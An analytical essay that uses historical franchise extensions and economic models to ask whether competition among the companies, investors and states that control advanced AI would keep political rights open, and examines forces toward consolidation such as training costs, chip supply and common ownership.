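# Rivalry and dispersed ownership among the holders of advanced AI: would they keep political power open?

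## The question and its terms

In August 1867 the British Parliament passed the Second Reform Act, which gave the vote to many working-class men in the towns and cities of England and Wales. According to UK Parliament, the electorate there roughly doubled, from one million men to two million. A Conservative government carried the Act, with the Earl of Derby as prime minister in the House of Lords and Benjamin Disraeli leading for him in the Commons.

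The Liberals had tried first, in 1866, when Earl Russell and William Gladstone proposed to lower the property test for town voters from premises worth £10 a year in rent to £7. Dissidents in their own party joined the Conservatives and beat the government by 11 votes, and the ministers resigned. Derby then took office for the third time without a majority in the Commons. He later told the Lords, in the debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Second Reading*, that he had not wanted to be "a mere stop-gap" until the Liberals settled their quarrels, and had looked for a course that would "convert, if possible, an existing minority into a practical majority".

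Disraeli's cautious bill of March 1867 offered the vote to householders who paid their local taxes in person, and gave wealthier men extra votes to balance them. Over the next four months the Commons removed most of the safeguards. The largest change came on 17 May, when the Liberal backbencher Grosvenor Hodgkinson moved to stop landlords collecting their tenants' local taxes with the rent. That practice had kept most such tenants off the voting register. Disraeli agreed on the spot, without asking the cabinet. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, estimates that this amendment alone added about half a million voters. Derby praised the finished Act while calling it "a leap in the dark", according to *Lord Derby* (2016). At the next election, in 1868, the enlarged electorate returned a Liberal majority.

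The historian Robert Saunders, replying to a review of his book *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867* (2011), judged that Disraeli was not a reformer by conviction. The Conservatives had resisted the first Reform Act in 1832 and had looked ever since like a party that distrusted the people. A Conservative bill that went further than the Liberals could change that impression. Huge crowds also demonstrated for reform in 1866 and 1867, and historians disagree about how far they forced Parliament to act.

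Political rights have often widened when people at the top were fighting each other and one side looked for help from below. The question is whether this would happen among those who own and command advanced artificial intelligence. Several companies build the most capable systems. They depend on other companies for chips and data centres and on investors for money, and governments can regulate them, buy from them or take them over. If all these parties keep competing, some may continue to want the public's support. But they may also merge or reach agreements with each other. And if AI does most of the work that people now do, the public may have little to offer even bitter rivals.

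### Elites, allies and leverage

An elite is the small group whose wealth, office or command of force lets it decide political outcomes. An elite split is a lasting conflict of interests between factions of that group, each trying to prevail over the other. A popular ally is a group outside the elite whose support a faction seeks by offering rights, policies or money. In 1867, Britain's Conservatives hoped that urban householders would become such an ally. The franchise is the legal right to vote, and extending it means giving that right to people who lacked it.

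Citizen leverage is the ability of ordinary people to withhold their work, taxes, military service and votes, or to threaten order in the streets. Londoners threatened order in July 1866, when a crowd forced its way into Hyde Park for a reform meeting, the police lost control, and the authorities called in troops. How much leverage people have depends on whom a ruler needs. A ruler's "winning coalition", as political scientists call it, is the people whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. Derby's winning coalition had to include Liberal members of Parliament because his own party could not outvote the opposition.

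AI holders are those who own or control advanced AI: developers, chip and cloud companies, their investors, and states. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best current performance. Consolidation means a fall in the number of independent AI holders, whether through market exit, merger, shared ownership, coordination or state takeover. Shared ownership and coordination count because two companies can stop acting independently while keeping separate names and offices.

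### Four conditions

Rivalry among AI holders protects citizens only if four things are true together.

1. The holders are divided. Competition for customers is not enough, since two companies can fight over every contract and still lobby side by side against a tax on both. Victorian party politics had its own version of this. For six years Derby was content to leave the Liberal prime minister Lord Palmerston in office, because, as *Lord Derby* explains, he expected Palmerston to hold off far-reaching change. The parties were rivals, and on the franchise their leaders wanted much the same thing.

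2. A faction gains by bringing in outsiders. British governments introduced five reform bills between 1852 and 1866, some Liberal and one Conservative, and passed none of them. Most members accepted some reform, but every scheme implied a different electorate and so different winners. A faction also has no reason to bring in more people than it can use. When the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, moved to include women in the 1867 bill, he found 72 other members willing to vote with him, and lost.

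3. The outsiders get lasting rights and not passing favours. The new voters of 1868 turned out the party that had enfranchised them, and they kept the vote. A cash payment or a free AI service gives its recipients no such security, because the giver can stop it once the contest is over.

4. The rivals compete by rules that let outsiders count. Derby needed votes in the Commons, and members of the Commons needed votes in their constituencies, so a change in who could vote changed who could win. Where rivals settle matters by force, or by who commands the most computing power, another million voters may alter nothing. Elections can continue on schedule while this happens, if the decisions that matter have moved beyond the reach of the people who win them.

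The requirement that all four hold is stricter than it may look. As an illustration, if each independently had an 80% chance of holding, all four would hold about 41% of the time. In reality they are linked, so the joint chance could be higher or lower. For example, a merger of the main developers would end a division and also remove a faction that might have gained from popular support.

### When courting the public pays

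The condition about a faction's gain can be put as a rule of thumb. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for AI holders. A faction courts outsiders when

(added chance of winning) × (value of winning) > cost of what it concedes.

The added chance is how much the outsiders' support raises the faction's chance of winning. The value of winning is how much better the faction's position is if it wins than if it loses. The cost is whatever the faction gives away, including influence its new allies may later use against it.

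Suppose a faction values victory at 100 units. Popular support raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%, which is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. If winning that support requires a concession that means giving up 15 units, the faction offers it. If machines then take over most of what its supporters used to supply, their support might raise the chance only from 40% to 45%. The gain falls to 5 units while the concession still means giving up 15, so the faction no longer offers it, though the two factions may be as hostile to each other as before.

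AI could also raise the prize. If victory were worth 1,000 units, an added chance of 5 percentage points would be worth 50, well above the 15 units the faction would concede. But the concession may well grow with the prize. Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, argues that the wider the gap between rich and poor, the more an elite stands to lose when voters can demand redistribution. If the new allies could claim 15% of whatever the winner gained, the faction would have to give up 150 units of a 1,000-unit prize, and it would again decline. When the concession is a fixed share of the prize, the size of the prize no longer affects the decision. The faction benefits only if the outsiders add more to its chance of victory than they take from the proceeds, which depends heavily on how much leverage citizens keep after automation.

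Another difficulty is that a faction will give up as little as it can to win support. If a tax rebate would win over the same people as a new right, the faction has good reason to offer the rebate instead. So the inequality can hold, and factions can really compete for citizens' support, without citizens gaining anything that lasts.

The rule also leaves out the possibility that a faction might come to terms with its rival or suppress the outsiders instead of courting them. Von Knebel attributes to the political scientist Robert Dahl the idea that contenders for power weigh what they would lose by tolerating their opponents against what they would lose by suppressing them, and that democracy prevails when they would lose less by toleration or more by suppression. Cheap automated policing would shift that comparison toward suppression. The rule leaves out the rival's response too. Once one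 party has offered reform, the other may have to match or exceed the offer to keep its position, and the public can then gain more than either party intended.

### Profits and votes

The discussion so far has divided people into an elite and a public. Share ownership complicates that division because a share in a company can carry two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on profits and on gains in the share price. Control rights are the power to choose directors and decide what the company does. In a company with one vote per share, each shareholder holds the two in equal proportion. Dual-class shares separate them by giving some holders a larger fraction of the votes than of the cash-flow rights.

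Meta, which owns Facebook and develops large AI models, is a clear case. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Open MIC, a group that works with shareholders, lists the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as owning 90% of Class B in 2025. A shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, puts his share of all votes at more than 61%. His share of the profits is far smaller. Attendance figures for Meta's May 2026 annual meeting, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, imply that all Class B shares together make up roughly 13% of the company's shares.

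*Meta AGM Results* reports that a proposal about the dual-class structure received 26.5% support at that meeting, and that Zuckerberg held about 3.42 billion votes. If he cast all of them against the proposal, more than three quarters of the other votes were in favour, and it still failed by a wide margin.

Other AI companies have chosen similar arrangements. Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reported in April 2026 that SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI developer xAI, planned to give insiders ten votes a share and the public one. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the AI developer Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale.

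Many people who don't think of themselves as investors own a little of the AI companies through a pension or an index fund, which holds every company in a market index, usually in proportion to its value. Governments can spread ownership further with a public stake, meaning shares in AI companies that a government or public fund holds on behalf of citizens. This raises a question separate from rivalry, which is whether AI companies still have a narrow group of owners if most citizens own part of them.

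The answer may differ for profits and for control. Millions of savers could share in Meta's profits, but at that meeting even their combined votes could not have carried a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed. Widely shared rights to profits might still matter a good deal, because people with a secure income from AI would have less financial need for a faction to court them. Whether that income was secure would depend on who controlled its terms.

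### Four views

On one view, division among AI holders will keep political power open, because competing factions will look for popular allies and give them rights in return for their support, as the British parties did.

Another view is that the division will not last, because the costs of building AI, the advantages of being ahead and the interests of states all push towards a few holders or just one.

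A third view is that even if the rivals stay divided, they will probably lose interest in the public once AI supplies the labour, revenue and force that elites used to need from citizens.

According to the last, pensions, index funds and public stakes can make the owners of AI a large group with a common interest in its profits, rather than a small class facing everyone else.

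## The view that divided elites widen political rights

People who have the vote seem to have good reason not to extend it, because each new voter makes their votes count for slightly less and, if politics consists of dividing a fixed sum of money, also wants a share. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, describes two main explanations economists have given for why elites extended the franchise anyway. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites did it to prevent revolution. Others argue that a faction within the elite stood to gain from a larger electorate. If the second explanation is right, political rights could widen even among people too weak to threaten revolution, which matters here because AI may leave citizens less able to make such threats.

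### How favours lose their value

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) look at how politicians win votes to explain what elites gain from extending the suffrage. A politician can offer favours to particular people, such as jobs, pensions and contracts, or a public good that benefits everyone in a town, such as a sewer system.

In their simplest example, a country has 100 people with £1 each, and 50 of them can vote. The government can take all £100 and either build a public good worth £3 to every person or hand the money to whomever it likes. Party A makes its promise, then Party B makes one, and each voter chooses the party that offers them more.

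If A promises the public good, B can win by 33 votes to 17. B spends the £100 on offering £3.03 to each of 33 voters, and offers nothing to the other 17 voters or to the 50 people without a vote. Promising favours would not help A, because B could drop one of the people A had favoured and use the money to outbid A for all the others. So the country gets favours worth £100, although the public good would have been worth £150 to the 50 voters.

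If all 100 people can vote, the £100 still buys only 33 of them, which is no longer a majority. B therefore has to promise the public good as well, and everyone gets something worth £3. The 17 voters who would have received nothing are £3 better off. The 33 whom B would have bought lose 3p each, though in the exact version of the model that loss shrinks to zero. If voters don't know in advance whether they will be among the 33 or the 17, they all have a reason to want the larger electorate.

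The example works only when the public good is worth between £2 and £4 to each person. Below £2, the 50 voters would do better sharing the £100 among themselves. Above £4, B could afford to buy fewer than 25 voters, so favours would lose even in the small electorate and nobody would need a reform.

In this example only a minority of the voters loses from favours, but in Lizzeri and Persico's full model most of the elite can lose. There the parties make their promises at the same time, choose how much of the public good to provide, and face voters with some loyalty to one party or the other. The parties give favours to the groups of voters who respond most to money. When the public good becomes valuable enough, the parties put most of the budget into it and only a few groups still receive favours. More than half of the elite then gets no favours and less of the public good than it wants. Since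 a larger electorate pushes both parties to provide more of it, this majority prefers any extension of the franchise to none, and a large extension to a small one.

Party loyalty keeps the majority from getting more of the public good by simply electing a party that promises it, with the franchise unchanged. A party that moved money from favours to the public good would win over some of the neglected voters, but many would stay with the other party. It would lose more votes among the swing voters whose favours it had cut. Enlarging the electorate changes this calculation for both parties at once.

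The same model also shows when elites refuse reform. If public goods are worth little, every group in the elite receives some favours and opposes reform. The most favoured group never gains from it. Reform also has to come through a party, so voters who want it may have to back a party they dislike. Lizzeri and Persico find that both parties will still promise reform if the public good is valuable enough and voters care enough about the future.

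They think that the growth of British cities made public goods valuable in this way. Cholera killed about 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832, and it spread beyond the poor districts. They also quote Lord John Russell, later the Earl Russell whose bill failed in 1866. In 1822 he counted how members of Parliament had voted on spending that he thought wasteful. Members for boroughs with fewer than 500 inhabitants supported it by 19 to 1, while members for boroughs with more than 5,000 opposed it by 66 to 47. Russell was campaigning for reform and chose the votes himself, but his argument that support is cheap to buy with other people's money in a small constituency is close to the model's.

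Lizzeri and Persico claim that reform can benefit most of an elite even without pressure from below, though they don't deny that British reformers felt such pressure.

### Recruiting voters who want the same policy

In that model, the new voters lean towards neither party. *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004) instead describes factions that choose whom to enfranchise based on the policies those people will support.

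Their elite consists of landowners and capitalists, who disagree about whether the government should tax everyone to promote industry, for example by improving transport or education. Landowners would pay the tax and get nothing for it, while capitalists would earn higher profits and industrial workers would earn higher wages because they would produce more. Farm wages would also rise as workers left for the factories, but farm labourers would gain less than industrial workers and might not think the gain worth the tax. The elite can always vote, but workers can vote only if they earn more than a certain income, and the governing party can change that threshold before an election. Policy then follows the preference of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend.

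Suppose there are 30 landowners, 40 capitalists, 50 industrial workers and 100 farm labourers, and the labourers want no spending. If only the elite votes, the middle voter is one of the more cautious capitalists. The capitalists' party wants the middle voter to be its own typical supporter, the capitalist in the middle of the 40. So it lowers the income threshold for voting just far enough to admit 30 industrial workers, who balance the 30 landowners. Admitting the other 20 workers would push taxes higher than the party wants.

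The landowners' party, by contrast, wants either a very small electorate or a universal one. If landowners outnumbered capitalists, it would keep the vote within the elite. But there are 30 landowners and 40 capitalists, so it needs the labourers' votes. A partial extension would only strengthen the capitalists, because industrial workers earn more than labourers and pass any income threshold first. If everyone votes, 130 of the 220 voters want no spending, and the landowners win.

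This would explain why conservatives have sometimes gone further than liberals, as Disraeli's party did in 1867. That year Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister, gave all men the vote in the North German Confederation. Llavador and Oxoby say he did so because he expected loyal country people to outvote the liberals, whose strength lay in the towns. Chilean conservatives extended the vote to poorer farm workers in 1874 with similar hopes. After winning a civil war in 1847, Swiss Liberals gave the vote to fewer people than their Conservative opponents had proposed, and then introduced a common currency and abolished local road tolls.

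Neither model requires the outsiders to riot or withhold their work. Lizzeri and Persico's model does require that new votes have a real effect on who governs, and that the elite want a public good as much as the newcomers do. Llavador and Oxoby's model requires a group of outsiders whose economic interests match those of one faction. The industrial workers in their model share a faction's interests because of wages, so this match could fail if machines did the work.

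Bismarck's reform also shows that a vote can decide little. Llavador and Oxoby quote the judgment that the reform came without parliamentary control of the government or secure civil liberties. Germans could elect a parliament, but the chancellor did not have to answer to it.

### Openings that begin inside a regime

Many rulers face no competitive elections. For them, the best-known account comes from the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who published a study in 1986 of how authoritarian regimes give way. Mainwaring (1989) explains in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation* that O'Donnell, Schmitter and several others trace the start of liberalization, meaning less repression and more civil liberty under the same regime, to a split among the rulers. Hard-liners resist liberalization, while soft-liners are willing to consider it and to negotiate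 with the opposition.

Soft-liners may be no kinder than hard-liners. In a passage that Biekart (2015) quotes, O'Donnell and Schmitter write that the two groups may at first have been equally ready to use repression. Soft-liners change because they come to believe that the regime will eventually need some kind of election to be legitimate and cannot wait too long before granting some freedoms.

A soft-liner who relaxes repression risks a coup by the hard-liners, so he has a reason to seek allies in the opposition. *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* treats this search for support outside the ruling group as the first critical threshold on the way to democracy. The new allies expect something in return, and once people can speak more freely, old opponents also re-enter politics and demand much more than the rulers meant to give. According to Mainwaring, the leaders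 who start the process usually want a limited opening that leaves them in power rather than democracy, and some agree to elections because they expect to win. They misjudge the public partly because they mistake the silence of a censored country for support. He gives the example of General Lanusse in Argentina, who in the early 1970s ended up accepting almost everything he had hoped to prevent.

So a split can widen political rights even if nobody at the top intended it to. Mainwaring notes that the original quarrel may have nothing to do with freedom. Nationalists inside a regime may object to free trade while still supporting authoritarian rule, and their dispute can give the opposition room to organise. Mainwaring also notes that the opposition often influences events from an early stage, so the split is rarely the whole cause, and that some openings end in renewed repression. In this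 account, outsiders must be able to organise and must have something that one side of the regime lacks, such as popularity or enough support to deter a coup.

### Newly rich groups and a state that takes

In *Inequality and Democratisation*, the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that economic growth under autocracy creates groups with money but no political rights. These groups fear their own government, because a ruler strong enough to protect their property is also strong enough to seize it, so they want institutions that will stop him from doing so.

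In their model a landed elite governs and takes part of everyone else's income. It can share power with the rising manufacturers and merchants. If it refuses, they decide whether to rebel, and they do so when

(chance of winning) × (gain from sharing power) > cost of rebelling.

Suppose the newly rich at first have a 25% chance of winning a rebellion and would gain 40 units if they won. Rebellion is worth 10 units to them, so if fighting would use up 15, they stay quiet. Industrial growth makes them stronger and gives them more to lose. With a 40% chance and a gain of 60 units, rebellion is worth 24, and the elite may prefer to share power before the newly rich rebel. In the basic version of this model, the threat comes from the newly rich, and the masses play no part.

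On this view, income inequality can help democracy if it reflects the rise of a new class. Ansell and Samuels compare countries by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. They put Britain at 0.51 in 1867 and China at 0.24 in 1880. Almost everyone in China was equally poor, so there was no large new class to demand protection. The comparison illustrates the idea, but two countries are too few to confirm it.

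Poor people might benefit from these protections too. In an interview published by the University of Oxford about their later book on the theory, they point out that autocrats have long taxed the poor heavily, for instance on salt, so limits on what a government can take also help the poor. They concede that a good deal of public spending reaches the upper middle classes first. The argument also depends on the new protections applying generally. If a ruler could reliably protect a few favoured businesses by private agreement, those businesses would have much less use for a parliament.

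### Why rival AI holders might need the public

Most adults in democracies already have the vote, so widening political rights there would largely mean giving voters more to decide. Legislatures could gain control over how governments use AI in policing and war. Citizens could gain the right to see safety findings, or to challenge decisions that AI systems make about them. In autocracies, people could still gain the vote itself.

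Holders of advanced AI have reasons to want different rules. A leading developer can benefit from licensing requirements that newcomers can't afford, while newcomers benefit from easy entry. A chip maker sells more if there are many developers and few limits on exports. Companies that use AI want low prices and the freedom to change suppliers, and they want developers to pay for damage their systems cause. An investor in a single developer gains when it beats the others, but an investor in all of them may prefer that none of them cuts prices. Governments want tax revenue and military advantage, and they don't want to depend on systems that a foreign rival can switch off.

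Any of these parties could find that some part of the public wants the same thing. Lizzeri and Persico mention the Victorian precedent of the Anti-Corn Law League, which joined manufacturers and workers, both of whom stood to gain from the removal of import duties that protected landowners. Parliament repealed the duties on grain in 1846. Similarly, companies that buy AI services and households that use them could campaign together against a developer that overcharged them.

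The argument about favours also applies to AI companies. If ten companies have regular access to ministers but three receive most of the contracts and exemptions, the other seven would be better off with open bidding and the same rules for everyone. If they can't get this from ministers in private, they have a reason to support public scrutiny of contracts and a stronger legislature. This is true even if they don't care about democracy, as long as they expect to usually be among the less favoured companies.

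A developer with great wealth and few political allies would resemble Ansell and Samuels's merchants. It might fear that the government would seize its models or ruin it with an arbitrary order, and so want independent courts and limits on executive power. Ordinary people could rely on the same courts. Within a government, officials who feared that a rival faction would gain control of the most powerful AI systems could seek support from legislators and the public, much as soft-liners turn to the opposition.

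Rivalry also gives AI holders a reason to expose one another. A competing developer has the expertise to recognise a false safety claim, and it may win customers by publicising it. A government has reason to investigate the AI systems of a hostile state. Suppose each rival independently has a 20% chance of discovering and revealing a dangerous practice. The chance that the public hears about it is 20% with one rival and about 67% with five. Citizens could then learn things they could not discover themselves, and a legislature could act on them.

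These chances depend heavily on the rivals being independent. If all five follow the same dangerous practice, each knows that accusing another will bring an accusation in return, so all may keep quiet. The argument for mutual checking is therefore strongest where a rival can accuse others of something it does not do itself.

AI could also weaken the step in Lizzeri and Persico's argument where favours are spread too thinly to win a majority. In their example, £100 could not buy a majority of 100 voters. If AI let a party provide a personal benefit, perhaps tailored legal help or tutoring, worth £3.03 for £1.51, the same £100 would buy 66 of them, and favours would win even with everyone voting. But AI might improve public goods just as much. If the public good became worth £6 to each person, a favour would have to be worth about £6.06 and would cost £3.03, so the party could again afford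 only 33. The argument therefore holds if AI improves public goods at least as fast as it makes personal favours cheaper, but nobody knows yet whether it will.

Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* notes that many contests in which both sides use AI enrich the companies that supply it, whichever side is ahead. For example, suppliers can profit both from citizens who use AI to write to officials and from officials who use it to answer them. So even a fierce dispute among the users of AI may not divide its developers. The article argues that people and governments can still fight back with antitrust law, protections for human rights and public alternatives to corporate AI. Developers who lost out to a dominant rival would have their own reasons to support antitrust cases.

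It also describes the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 request for public comments on internet regulation. Broadband companies organised millions of fraudulent comments opposing the rules, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions supporting them. Modern AI makes such comments easier to produce and harder to recognise. A faction that can fake public support in a consultation has less need to earn it, though faking support in an election is much harder.

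### Would a faction admit only its own supporters?

A faction that needs some outsiders can try to pick only the ones it trusts. Both franchise models allow for this. Lizzeri and Persico expect an elite that can choose its new voters to "cherry-pick" the groups that respond least to politicians' promises, because those groups will claim the fewest favours. The capitalists' party in Llavador and Oxoby's model stops extending the vote as soon as its policy is safe. An AI developer might likewise campaign for the rights of its own customers or shareholders and no one else's.

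Langtry describes an elite that widens rights without giving up any power. In his model, the elite can seize what outsiders produce, so outsiders produce little. The elite therefore gives some outsiders secure property and a share of whatever it seizes, until seizing is no longer worthwhile. If each £1 of public spending is worth 10p to each person, the elite stops growing at ten members, because each member's share of a seized £1 is then also 10p. The remaining outsiders then find it worthwhile to produce, and they benefit from the public spending. But property rights never reach everyone, and the outsiders never get a say in policy. Langtry suggests China's economic reforms after 1978 as an example.

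Britain's elite widened political rights selectively. Parliament gave the middle classes more influence over town government, which managed streets and drains, while reducing the influence of people who depended on poor relief over the bodies that paid for it. Lizzeri and Persico describe laws of 1818–19 and 1834 that let wealthier people cast up to six votes on those bodies.

One reply is that a faction may gain from giving the vote to people whose support it can't rely on. Lizzeri and Persico deliberately assumed that new voters favour neither party, and in their model most of the elite still wanted to extend the vote, because a larger electorate changed what every politician had to offer. The argument holds only if the elite values something that can't easily be restricted to its friends. Clean water in a crowded city was one example. Protection against a dangerous AI system might be another,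 if an accident in one company's data centre could hurt the owners of all the others.

Factions also choose different outsiders to enfranchise. In the example with 220 voters, the capitalists wanted industrial workers and the landowners wanted farm labourers. If the parties alternate in office and neither can take the vote away again, people left out by one party may get the vote from the other. The second condition is essential because a divided elite can also narrow the franchise. According to Llavador and Oxoby, French conservatives removed about 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850 after opponents began to win by-elections.

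Even a small extension of political rights can grow without anyone intending it. Sweden's voting law did not change between 1872 and 1908, but wages rose and more men passed its income test. In the towns, the share of men who could vote rose from 21% to 45%. A right that depended on using an AI service could spread in a similar way as the service became cheaper, though it would be less secure than a vote.

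Factions are often wrong about whom they can trust. The Conservatives lost in 1868, and Lizzeri and Persico note that the reformers of 1884 also lost the next election. Bismarck's new voters turned out to include many socialists, and in 1878 he responded with laws against their movement. AI may help future elites predict how people will vote, which would make such mistakes rarer. But voters can change their minds once their right to vote is secure, and the losing faction then has good reason to make them a better offer.

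## The view that control of AI will consolidate

Factions look for popular allies only while they remain divided, and any of at least six developments might end the divisions among AI holders. If each had an independent 20% chance of leaving AI with a few holders who act together, the chance that at least one would do so is about 74%. The six are not really independent, and each has something working against it, but rivalry will last only if it survives all of them.

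### Large fixed costs

Training a frontier model costs the developer the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Serving one more customer costs relatively little, so the average cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows.

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion a year on training and $20 a year on serving each customer. The larger has 100 million customers, so training costs it $10 per customer, for a total of $30. The smaller has 10 million customers, so training costs it $100 per customer, for a total of $120. If the larger developer charges $60 a year and the smaller matches that price, the larger makes $3 billion a year and the smaller loses $600 million.

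Rising training costs make it harder for small developers to compete. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. If customers pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, the market can support twelve developers that each spend $1 billion on training. If each must spend $3 billion, it can support only four. The $12 billion would also have to triple to keep all twelve in business, and Korinek and Vipra think it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. One model can also write computer code, edit text and give health advice, so a developer that has paid for training can enter many industries at little extra cost.

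The market did not look like a monopoly when they wrote. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* reported that an earlier version of their study led to warnings of extreme concentration. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers.

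Fierce competition can itself lead to consolidation. If the two developers in the example offer equally good models, each can win customers by cutting its price towards $20. At $22, even the larger one earns only $200 million towards its $1 billion cost of training. Only developers with another source of income or very patient investors will survive. Korinek and Vipra point out that many online platforms went through years of competition and heavy losses before one or a few came to dominate.

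People join a social network because their friends are on it, but they gain little when other people use the same chatbot. Customers' conversations do provide data for improving a model, which could favour the developer with the most customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates how strong this effect must be to turn a market with a few competitors into a monopoly. But Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that extra data can benefit a trailing company more than the leader if each addition is worth much less than the one before.

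Imitation is a more direct threat to large developers. Some companies release open-weight models, publishing the trained model's numerical parameters so that others can run and adapt it. If the smaller developer could adapt such a model for $100 million, its average cost would fall to $30, the same as the larger developer's. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho says that a future of cheap, widely available AI became more likely when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. R1 matched leading American models with fewer resources.

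Carvalho doubts that this settles the matter. More advanced models may still need enormous computing power, and governments may restrict open models for security reasons. Profits may also move to other companies. In the 1990s investors expected suppliers of internet equipment such as Cisco to profit most from the internet, but Google, Facebook and Amazon did. Cheap models could similarly leave a few companies in control of the applications built on them.

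Customers can keep developers competing by buying from several of them. A business that can run its software on any of three models can leave a supplier that raises its prices. If it dismisses staff and reorganises its work around one model, it loses that freedom, and the supplier can then charge almost as much as switching would cost. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards to make switching easier.

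### When a lead grows

A developer can use its best model to speed up research on the next one. If its models then improve faster than its rivals' models, it will have an even better research tool for the model after that. Korinek and Vipra argue that the leader could keep pulling further ahead in this way, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would speed up without any additional researchers or chips. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Progress speeds up by itself when

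(% increase in yearly efficiency gains) ÷ (% increase in efficiency that caused it) > 1.

If the ratio is below 1, efficiency still improves, but its growth rate falls.

Their model describes a single AI system, but it can be extended to two developers that have the same staff and chips and learn nothing from each other. The one behind then reaches each level of efficiency a fixed number of months after the leader. The size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency triples every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival. The same lead makes it about 3.2 times as efficient if growth speeds up to tenfold a year, and only about 1.2 times if growth slows to 1.5-fold. The gap in months can also grow if the leader's better models bring in money that it spends on more chips.

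Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AI has not reached this threshold. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. To keep progress from slowing, those points would have to double the productivity of AI research, a gain of about 15% per point. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise productivity by only about half. The estimate depends partly on people's impressions of their own work, but the gain appears to be increasing. Even above the threshold, progress could stall if AI produced ideas faster than a developer could find the chips to test them.

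Rivals also learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers whose improvements spread when they hire from the same pool of people, reuse software and share findings. In a simple example, one developer gains an extra unit of capability. After the next round of development, it retains 0.7 units of that gain and its rival has gained 0.4. Their combined gain has grown from 1 to 1.1, while the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.3. If the leader had kept everything to itself and its own gain had grown to 1.1, the gap would also have grown to 1.1. So AI progress could speed up a great deal without producing a single winner, if enough of it spreads to rivals.

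Competition may reduce how much knowledge leaks between AI developers. According to Korinek and Vipra, most developers shared their research on model design quite freely until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and competition then made them more secretive. A developer can also keep its best model for its own researchers. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could require companies to share research results and give outsiders access to their best tools without delay, though this could also spread dangerous capabilities.

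### Chips, data centres and electricity

A developer with excellent researchers and many customers can still depend on one company for its chips or data centres. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) divides the industry into layers, including capital, hardware, infrastructure, data, research and models. Power over any of these layers can limit competition in the others. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics chips in data centres, while competition between models was fierce.

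Scarcity alone can reduce the number of developers. If a country can supply 12 gigawatts of electricity to frontier AI, it has room for twelve developers that need one gigawatt each, but only three that need four each. Developers that signed long contracts early may keep their place even if newcomers have better ideas.

A supplier can also use its position against a customer that competes with it. Microsoft was for a time OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. A company that only sells chips instead benefits from having many developers, because it then has more customers and a stronger bargaining position.

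High chip prices give other companies a reason to enter the market. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all developed their own AI chips, which reduces dependence on Nvidia. But few companies can afford to do this, and most that can are already large cloud companies, so a small developer may be able to avoid relying on Nvidia only by relying on one of them.

Some economists object to treating a large market share as proof of market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Carl Shapiro's argument that a market can become more concentrated because efficient companies win customers from worse ones. This is a good reason not to punish a company for succeeding, but it does little to show that elites will remain divided. A company that drives out its rivals by making a better product still leaves fewer independent holders of AI.

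### Investors who own all the rivals

Competition can weaken even if no company disappears. Suppose developer A could earn an extra $10 million by cutting its price, but the cut would cost developer B $15 million. B loses more than A gains because customers of both companies end up paying less. An investor who owns shares only in A would want the cut. An investor who owns 5% of each company, which economists call common ownership, would gain $500,000 from A but lose $750,000 from B, and so would prefer that A keep its price the same.

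Common ownership could also weaken political rivalry. Suppose companies A and B want different licensing rules, and whichever gets its way will earn an extra $100 million. An investor with equal stakes in both would gain the same amount whichever one wins, so by the rule of thumb for when factions court the public, no concession would be worth making. The companies might still fight because their managers want to win, but their shared owners would have no reason to pay for it.

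Common ownership matters here only if the common owners can influence managers, or at least fail to push them to compete. A founder who holds most of the votes in one company can ignore these owners. A company can also try to prevent common ownership. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI insisted in October 2024 that investors in its latest funding round not invest in its rivals.

The argument is weaker for an index fund that holds shares across the whole stock market, because it also holds shares in many of the companies that buy AI. If A's price cut saved those companies $6 million, a fund with equal stakes in all of them would gain on balance. Investors who hold mainly AI companies have a stronger reason to prefer high prices. Economists disagree about how much common ownership reduces competition in practice.

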